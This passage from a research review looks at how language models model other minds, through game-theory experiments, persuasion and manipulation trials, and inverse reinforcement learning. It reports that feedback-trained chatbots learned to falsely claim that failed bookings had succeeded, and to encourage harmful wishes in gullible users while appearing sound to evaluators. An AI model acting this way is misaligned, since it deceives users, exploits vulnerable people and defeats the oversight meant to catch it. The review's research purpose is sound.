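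In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch channel as "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions of Gemma's internal numbers mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. A predictor can therefore know a lot about what is happening in another mind without knowing what would change its behaviour.

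In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right for the models tested so far, but most of the comparisons used small models, and none shows whether the most capable systems of late 2026 have an advantage in predicting themselves.

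### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Models also have beliefs about how other AI systems reason, or at least act as if they do. Economists study such beliefs with a game called a beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Level-k reasoning describes how players might choose. A level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses 2/3 × 50 = 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 2/3 × 33.3 = 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches the Nash equilibrium of 0 as k increases. If players are trying to win, we can infer from their guesses how deeply they expect others to reason.

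In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play this game, in 4,200 trials. Each model played 50 times against each of three kinds of imagined opponent: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Twelve of them had a median guess of 0 against AIs, and the medians of the other nine ranged from 1 to 15.

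Kim calls this difference self-awareness and concludes that the models see themselves as more rational than humans. A simpler reading is that they expect AIs to be good at game theory. Either way, the models pass Premack and Woodruff's check because their predictions change with the actor, though those predictions could still be wrong.

Kim reports an average guess for each of the 28 models. Against AIs, these averaged 8.6, so the winning number, two-thirds of the average, would have been about 5.8. A player joining this pool should have guessed about 6. A guess of 0 would have lost to any guess between 0 and about 11. If every model had played its median guess, the winning number would have been about 5.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5 and o3, which guessed 0.

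The comparison is a little unfair to the models that guessed 0, because they had no information about which AIs they were playing. Two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, account for about a third of the average, with guesses of around 47 and 35. But even if only the 21 models had played, the winning number would have been a little over 3. Among the 12 that typically guessed 0, it would have been about 1, because most of them sometimes guessed higher. Expecting every AI to play 0 is therefore an error, and it is the one projection would produce, by assuming that everyone else has solved the game too. The error gets smaller as the weaker models drop out.

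The guesses were slightly lower again when the opponents were "AI models like you", which Kim takes as a sign that models rank themselves above other AIs. But this version is a poor test of prediction, because if all the players are copies that give the same answer, they tie whatever number they choose.

### Guesses about people

When playing against humans, the models typically guessed 20, which implies that they expected people to average 30. In Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, people averaged 36.7, so the winning guess was about 24.5. The models overestimated how far people reason, as GPT-4o did with gambles, but by much less. Nagel's players are only a rough standard, because other groups play differently and game theory experts guess lower.

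More capable models were not noticeably better at this. Against humans, the median guess was 22 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 21.8 for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 guessed 19. Many of the guesses were close to 22.2, which is what a level-2 player would guess. The game is a standard classroom example, so the models' guesses may come from accounts of human play in their training data rather than from reasoning about what people would do.

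*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko et al., 2025) offers similar evidence. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that it found leading models guessed around 18 where people guessed 37. Teo rightly takes this gap as a sign that the models do not play like people, but the gap exaggerates how badly they predict people. Someone trying to beat players who average 37 should guess about 25, so a guess of 18 is too low by 7, not by 19. A model that simulated people perfectly would guess 37 on average and would usually lose to them.

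### Reasoning at a fixed depth

Teo's own experiments tested whether Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, change their depth of reasoning as a game goes on. In the beauty contest, each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses were spread over several levels of reasoning. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest almost always guessed 44.44, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, as if it had started from the highest possible number rather than the average of random guesses.

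Making the models' answers more random only widened the spread around the same number. Mixing models with different settings produced a spread closer to that of people. Copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a crowd of people, even if they get the average right.

Teo used a public goods game to see whether the models adapt. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round, for ten rounds. Every token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gains 0.6 tokens overall, but the contributor loses 0.6. In the human data, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions by models of every size rose slightly.

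When Teo told the largest model the other players' average contribution, it adjusted to them much as people do, giving about half a token more for each extra token in that average. In the repeated game, however, it did not lower its contributions over time, and it usually contributed as much as before in a round that Teo had announced as the last. Teo concludes that the models recall a depth of reasoning that suits the type of game, then keep to it instead of updating their beliefs.

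The steady contributions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The models played in groups of copies, so an agent whose partners kept contributing had little reason to change its expectations. The behaviour in the last round fits Teo's conclusion better, but Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark in which more capable models stopped cooperating at the end. A fixed depth of reasoning may be a limitation of these small models from 2024 and not of language models in general. A fixed depth would also make such models easy to predict, since anyone who had seen the largest one play the beauty contest a few times could predict its next guess to two decimal places.

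### Opponents that adapt

Theoretical results on mutual prediction suggest that an opponent is harder to predict when it is also trying to predict you. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models play repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. As in matching pennies, the seeker wins a round if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins otherwise.

The opponents are programs. The simplest adaptive program learns how often the model chooses each place. Others treat the model as a learner too, and work out what it has concluded from their past moves. Xie and colleagues can look up what each program believes and how likely it is to choose each place, so they can score a model separately on winning and on predicting its opponent.

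Larger models did not do better against the most sophisticated of these programs. In matches of 50 rounds, with one point for each win and minus one for each loss, Qwen2.5-3B averaged −4.9 as the seeker and −11.1 as the hider. Qwen2.5-72B, with 24 times as many parameters, did worse in both roles, averaging −13.0 and −16.1. In games like this, extra skill may make a player more predictable and therefore easier to exploit, but Xie and colleagues did not test that explanation.

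Training the 7-billion-parameter model on good moves raised its average score as the seeker from −13.5 to 2.3. But in a small test on recorded games, a version trained this way had a root-mean-square error of about 36 percentage points when it estimated how likely the opponent was to choose a given place. Always answering 50 per cent would have given an error of about 23 points. The model had learned to win more often without learning to predict its opponent, as Sohail's results had also suggested of DeepSeek and Gemini.

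The researchers then trained the model to forecast these probabilities directly. Its typical error fell from 28 to 10 points when they told it the type and settings of the program it was facing. When they removed this information, the error rose to about 23 points. Further training, with the information missing from half of the examples, reduced this error to about 18 points. The improvement was uneven, and predictions of the simplest adaptive program got worse.

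The small model therefore had less trouble predicting a kind of mind it had been told about than working out which kind it was facing. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference. When Xie and colleagues gave it an opponent's rules, it worked out the probability of the next move almost exactly in 52 of 54 cases. When they gave it the opponent's current beliefs instead, it chose the best move 96 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent without them. These tests used only six matches each, but the differences are large.

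Without the rules or the opponent's beliefs, GPT-5.4 had to infer everything from the moves so far. Asking it to state what the opponent believed before forecasting the next move did not reliably improve its forecasts. Its estimates of those beliefs were typically off by 16 percentage points, worse than the 11-point error from always answering 50 per cent. The opponents were short programs that chose between only two moves, far simpler than a person or another language model.

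## Persuasion and manipulation

You can change someone's mind without knowing much about them. Suppose you want a stranger to choose an even chance of $100 over a certain $45. You could point out that the gamble is worth $50 on average, an argument you could give to anybody. If you knew the stranger owed $40 by tonight, you would expect that argument to fail and look for another. Only tailoring the argument to the stranger in this way requires an accurate model of them.

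*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that learns a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could identify the arguments that would best overcome that user's resistance. In the largest trial so far, chatbots were persuasive without information about the individual, and having it made only a small difference. Such tailoring would be the main danger if the difference were large.

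### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, such as the gamble's expected value, and works only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Falsely telling the stranger that the offer ends in one minute is manipulation, even if the stranger then wins the $100.

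A trial that measures only changes of opinion therefore can't show whether anyone was manipulated. Akbulut and her colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both opinions and tactics in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to steer people towards one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds, or one of two food supplements. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured the same option.

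In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it did not. Yet Gemini changed people's views on policy about equally with and without the instructions, and usually did better than the cards in both cases. The tactics did seem to help on the other topics, where Gemini with the instructions more often strengthened people's existing views about the funds and more often got people to switch supplements. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so even a good model of how Americans respond to persuasion could be a poor guide to how Indians respond.

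### GPT-4 with personal details

The best-known evidence that personal information helps with persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

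When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, the odds that they ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than with human opponents who lacked those details (95 per cent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7). Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was 21.9 per cent, which could easily be chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the details.

The trial shows that GPT-4 with personal details out-argued people, but not whether the details were the reason. The original paper reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the details, which suggested that GPT-4 made good use of what it knew about each person. In an *Author Correction* (2026) published in September, Salvi and colleagues explain that this result came from a calculation error. They now estimate that the details raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7 per cent, with an interval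 from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase.

### A trial with 77,000 people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations moved opinion by about 9 points on average, and in one of the experiments more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

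The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. The other two also used details such as age and party, either to train the model or to train a second model that picked the most promising reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1.

Model size mattered somewhat more. Ten times the computing power was associated with an extra 1.59 points, though there was no reliable trend among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Size helped even less in an earlier experiment where people read a single message instead of having a conversation. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people and found that the leading models were barely more persuasive than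 models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic.

Post-training had larger effects. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models and brought Llama-3.1-8B, which could run on a laptop, up to about the level of the older GPT-4o. The model that chose the replies is a forward model of people, so accurate prediction did help with persuasion. But adding information about the individual improved the results only slightly, so most of the benefit came from predicting how people in general would respond.

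Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. Both rely heavily on the listener's own outlook.

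When the newer GPT-4o used the information strategy, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. The errors were probably not the reason it persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make that model more persuasive. Still, a conversation in which more than a third of the claims are inaccurate is hard to call rational persuasion by Akbulut's definition, even if it looks like a well-supported argument.

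### Why the trials seem to disagree

Salvi's main result compares GPT-4 with people, while Hackenburg's result on personalisation compares language models with and without information about the user. A model that can produce relevant facts within seconds may beat a human debater even if it doesn't know the listener's age. The corrected estimate of how much personal details helped GPT-4 is also uncertain enough to be compatible with a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg found.

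Conversation may also make the extra details less useful, because every version of a chatbot reads what the person writes and can respond to their objections without a profile of them. Binz and colleagues likewise found that descriptions of people added almost nothing to a record of their earlier choices.

The type of information used to personalise messages could matter too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reported that ChatGPT could influence attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health with messages matched to people's personality, political orientation or moral outlook. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that some researchers recommend using psychological traits like these instead of demographic details, and that differences in how studies personalise may explain their conflicting results. Hackenburg's trial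 is strong evidence about the use of demographics and stated opinions in political conversations, but weaker evidence about a system with years of information about someone.

Newer trials support the finding that chatbots can out-persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 in which chatbots and people argued in favour of immigration. The chatbots' average effect on a two-way measure of opinion was 0.203, compared with 0.135 for the people. Other work suggests that gaining someone's trust is not enough to change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations. Its emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change what they gave.

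### Planning to change a belief

An open-ended conversation gives a persuader many ways to succeed, so it is a poor test of whether the persuader understands the listener. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames in which general arguments don't work. The target chooses among three proposals and initially prefers C, but the persuader wants the target to choose A. Nine facts describe how the proposals affect three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine and cannot lie, while the target doesn't know four of them.

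A target who learned everything would choose B, so the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others. In one game, the target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader adds that B slows development and increases trust, the target will choose B.

The target of the persuasion was a program that always chose the best proposal for its own values, given what it knew. It answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing. In some games the persuader was shown what the target knew and wanted, and in others the persuader had to ask. The 124 human players won 22 per cent of the games in which they were shown this information and 29 per cent of those in which they had to ask, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78 per cent of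 its games when it was shown the information, but when it had to ask, its win rate was not reliably above the 10 per cent that the researchers treated as chance.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's newer o3, then replaced the program with people. Some pretended to have values the researchers had assigned them. Others chose according to their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

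| Target | People, had to ask | o3, had to ask | People, could see | o3, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts, which is a bad strategy because revealing the wrong fact can lose the game. It could plan when someone told it what the target wanted, but it was poor at finding this out itself.

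This weakness mattered much less with human targets. When people were assigned values that o3 could not see, o3 asked a question in fewer than half of its games and still won 51 per cent. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 per cent of those games. One reason for the difference is that people often volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. Another is that the program kept its first choice when two options looked equally good to it, while a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. The human targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice, so mistakes don't explain the difference. The experiment therefore shows that o3 could persuade people without planning around hidden beliefs, but it doesn't show that o3 did so by manipulation.

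The bottom row of the table also complicates the case against personalisation. With people who had their own values, o3 won 43 per cent of the time when it had to ask and 94 per cent when it could see what they knew and wanted. That is a much larger benefit than Hackenburg found, perhaps because o3 had a list of exactly which facts each person lacked. However, the comparison includes only 41 games, and the difference is no longer significant under looser rules for including games.

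A persuader can also change what someone believes by changing what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) put language models inside stories like the one about Sally and Anne. A model might have to make Sally believe her marble is in the basket when it is in the box. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't persuade anyone by talking. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

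GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, who had each passed two simple tasks to qualify. Both people and models found it easier to create true beliefs than false ones, because creating a false belief requires keeping someone from seeing the truth. Slater and colleagues find this difference encouraging, though it was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models.

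They also turned each task into ordinary questions about what the characters believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly on 84 per cent of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-5. But when the models had to create the beliefs themselves, Gemini succeeded 34 per cent of the time and GPT-5 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were also slightly better than GPT-5 at answering the questions and much worse at creating the beliefs. A high score on a theory-of-mind test is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can influence beliefs. Similarly, models in Ackerman's game often failed to use what they could say about a teammate.

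These characters are much easier to model than real people. They go wherever the model sends them, believe what they see, and never question repeated requests to leave the room. GPT-5's success shows that it can plan when it already knows how the characters' minds work, but not that it could have found out what the targets in MindGames wanted.

### What training on approval teaches

Developers can unintentionally teach a model to influence people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Over several rounds, it talked with simulated users, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, and trained on the results.

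Some of the tactics the chatbot learned would work on almost anyone. When its ticket-booking tool failed, users gave poor ratings if the chatbot admitted it, so it learned to pretend that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. It didn't need to know anything about the particular user, because no user could see the error.

In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to tell users apart. Some users had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. The others seemed independent and rated sensible advice more highly. Even when only 2 per cent of users were of the first kind, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to behave well with everyone else.

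Even such a small group can affect training. Suppose the susceptible 2 per cent rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. One that encourages the susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice earns 1. The gain is small, but the ratings from the other 98 per cent don't fall, so training can keep favouring this behaviour.

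The chatbot could target users this way without a deep understanding of anyone, because it only had to connect a cue in the text with the response that earned a better rating, much as Clever Hans connected a questioner's posture with the moment to stop tapping. The targeting is also hard to detect, because an evaluator who talks to the chatbot as an independent person will see only good advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

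The main weakness of the experiment is that language models played the users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flatter chatbots much more than real people do, and that their conversations grow less like real ones as they go on. Williams's results are therefore weak evidence of how often real users would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough, which is plausible, although chatbots are rarely told how gullible a real user is.

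*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines what happens when a model can't tell which users reward flattery. If 60 per cent of them do, the model will get more reward by flattering everyone. Researchers trained models to be empathetic with a mixed group of users, some of whom were at fault in the situation they described. After training, the models could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't, but they were readier to endorse both, even when users explicitly asked for the opposite.

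### Should AI systems model people at all?

If understanding people makes manipulation easier, one response is to build AI systems that know as little about people as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that this approach deserved much more work, though they did not claim it was certain to be better.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's work can be harder to check if the AI has an accurate model of the people checking it. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system, and experts think the plan looks good. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, the experts' approval is good evidence that the plan is good. If it also has an accurate model of the experts, it may have found a plan that looks good to them but isn't. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies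 past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student gets better at passing the exam, the mark becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows.

They also worry that a bug in the goals of a system that can predict people's mistakes could do more damage than the same bug in a system that only solves puzzles, because a small change could make it exploit those mistakes. Garrabrant later put more weight on the difficulty of detecting manipulation. He argued that inspectors might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether it is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them.

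Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, agreed that modelling people brings some risk but thought that trying to avoid it was unlikely to work. An AI learns something about people from almost any feedback they give, especially if they judge its reasoning as well as its results. Shah thought this oversight was worth the risk. He thought that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, so he would rather steer AI towards physics and engineering than towards sales and marketing. He also doubted that keeping a vastly more capable system ignorant of people would protect anyone, because it could learn about them quickly if it had a reason to.

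Kumar and Garrabrant had acknowledged many of the difficulties themselves. They noted that even a transport plan contains information about people, because it has to suit the passengers, and that a system trained on human writing and video is much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in an artificial world.

For language models, that largely settles the question in Shah's favour. Predicting human writing already gives them a useful model of people, and nobody knows how to remove it while keeping the rest of what they have learned. Withholding personal data would protect privacy and might prevent some targeting, but Hackenburg's models were persuasive without it. The proposal makes more sense for specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that doesn't require a model of people.

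Kumar and Garrabrant's point about checking still applies to language models. In Williams's experiment, the ratings kept rising as the advice got worse, so a developer who judged the chatbot by those ratings would have thought it was improving. Developers need some evidence that does not depend on what the user thinks at the time, such as whether the ticket exists or whether the claims in a political argument are true.

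## Learning human values from behaviour

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs an accurate model of what that person wants. People make mistakes and approve of things that are bad for them, so it is not enough to predict what they will do or which answers they will approve of.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main mathematical method for working out what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a machine learns to act in ways that maximise its total score. The inverse method infers the reward function from a person's actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred rewards have to be correct if the aim is to find out what a person wants, but not if the aim is only to imitate an expert.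 Imitation is of little use when the AI has to do better than the person or act in situations the person has never faced.

### The noisy-rational model

To infer a person's rewards from their actions, an observer needs a model of how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is the noisy-rational model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), where the value includes the later rewards the action leads to. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls β the rationality constant. At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the action with the highest value.

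Suppose someone chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time. With two options, the model sets the odds of choosing A at exp(β × the value gap). The odds here are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so β times the gap is about 1. If β is 1, A is better for this person by 1 unit. If β is 0.2, because they choose carelessly, A is better by 5 units. If β is −1, they tend to choose what is worse for them, and B is better by 1 unit. The last case roughly describes a smoker who wants to quit and still buys cigarettes on 73 per cent of trips to the shop. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching more choices between A and B cannot show which is right.

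Confusing a β of 1 with a β of 0.2 can be harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a wrong positive β leaves the ranking of all possible plans unchanged, because it scales every value gap by the same factor. But using a single β causes errors when the person's real β varies. Suppose the same person also chooses C over D 73 per cent of the time, but faces that choice only late at night, when their β is 0.2. C then matters five times as much to them as A does, but an observer who uses a single β will treat the two as equal. The same error occurs when an observer uses one β to compare a careful person with a careless one.

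Random noise also can't account for mistakes that lean in one direction. If people valued only the average payoff, a 50 per cent chance of $100 would be worth $5 more to them than a certain $45. With a β of 0.1 per dollar, the model predicts that 62 per cent will gamble, and no positive β makes the $45 the more popular choice. If 70 per cent of people take the $45, the observer has to conclude either that they are choosing badly or that they value something besides the average payoff, such as certainty. A financial adviser would recommend the gamble in the first case and the $45 in the second.

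Developers already use the noisy-rational model to train AI assistants. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to give answers scores that explain those comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula that links scores to comparisons is the noisy-rational model for two options, with β set to 1. If raters often prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the formula cannot treat this as a mistake, so the reward model learns to score the confident wrong answer higher.

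### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is much larger than an unknown β. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

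They assume that the observer already knows everything the person would do in every situation. This observer meets the standard of fidelity perfectly and can learn nothing more by watching, but still can't tell what the person wants. Observing the person in more environments often reduces ordinary ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but it need not reduce this one.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running any pair gives the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs come close to that limit, because they need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. In one, the person wants nothing and follows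 a fixed set of rules. In another, the person acts perfectly and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do. In a third, the person always does what they most want to avoid.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. One can negate the reward function in the true pair and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program barely grows. An AI that settled on this version would work to bring about what the person most wants to avoid.

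Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the remaining step but do not prove it. They conjecture that any sensible account of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A sensible account has to state how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which people judge differently depending on their culture, their individual views, and even the order in which questions are asked. The conjecture seems likely, but nobody can check it without already having a sensible account whose complexity they can measure.

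### Extra assumptions and other evidence

People constantly infer what others want and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

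One candidate assumption is resource rationality, which Ho and Griffiths describe as maximising expected utility given the effort of thinking and the limits of the mind. On this view, many biases are sensible shortcuts. For example, someone may take the first decent sandwich because comparing forty would take too much effort, so the choice need not reflect strange tastes. The assumption rules out the planner that does everything backwards, because saving effort would not explain its behaviour. But an observer still has to know how much effort thinking takes a person, and some mistakes may not save any.

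A more accurate model of behaviour would not be enough to identify people's values. Prospect theory, for example, includes people's strong dislike of losses, but it does not establish whether that dislike is part of what they want or an error they would be glad to have corrected.

Speech is another source of evidence. The person with the $45 can say that they owe $40 by tonight, which no number of observed gambles would reveal. Speech is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too, and the observer has to assume that what people say about themselves is mostly true. That assumption is much weaker than near-perfect rationality and is usually reasonable.

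How closely people's statements match their choices depends on how one measures the match. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. People who said a quality was important gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on text-based measures of the same quality. A system that optimised those measures for the qualities people said they valued would have given them little that they wanted.

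### Learning the biases

An AI could try to learn people's biases instead of assuming particular ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who thinks instead that the student overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant that believed this could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

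Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of the agents also chose their moves with some randomness. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the agents' rewards. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. They also checked how often the method predicted an agent's next move after the grid's walls changed.

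| What the method assumed or learned | Share of true reward earned, average of 12 agents | Correct predictions of the perfect planner's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed noisy-rational planning | 80% | 60% |
| Learned planning from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% | 64% |
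| Learned planning and rewards together, from scratch | 3% | 72% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model, provided the method had either a set of tasks with known rewards or a starting assumption that the agents were fairly good at getting what they wanted.

Without that help, the method predicted the agents' moves more accurately than any other, but it was the least accurate at inferring what they wanted. It also made the best predictions for the short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident agents. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this gap between prediction and inference. When a network can freely adjust both the planner and the rewards, many combinations of the two predict the right moves, but only a few of them represent the agent's real wants in the rewards, where the researchers look for them.

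For an agent that planned perfectly, the learned planners also recovered less of the reward than an exact planning program did (86 to 89 per cent, compared with 98 per cent). Shah and colleagues thought that better neural planners would reduce this loss. They did not test the approach on people, and they assumed that an agent plans in the same way on every task. That assumption is doubtful for people, who may be careful with money but not with deadlines.

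### What a wrong model of people costs

No model of human choice will be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate found that even a small error in the model can, in the worst case, lead to a large error about values. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all plans in the same order, to 1. If an observer is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about what effects actions have, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more, which is about the distance between two unrelated sets of values.

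Suppose someone counts tomorrow's feelings at 95 per cent of today's. A rich dessert would give her 95 units of pleasure today and 100 units of discomfort tomorrow, so she doesn't mind whether she has it. An observer who knows about the discomfort, but thinks she counts tomorrow at 90 per cent, will infer from her indifference that the dessert gives her 90 units of pleasure, which is 5 too low. If the real figures were 95,000 and 100,000, she would behave in exactly the same way, but the observer would be wrong by 5,000, which might be more than everything else she cares about. Even a slight error in the discount rate can therefore produce an arbitrarily large error about her pleasure, if the hidden pleasures and pains are large enough.

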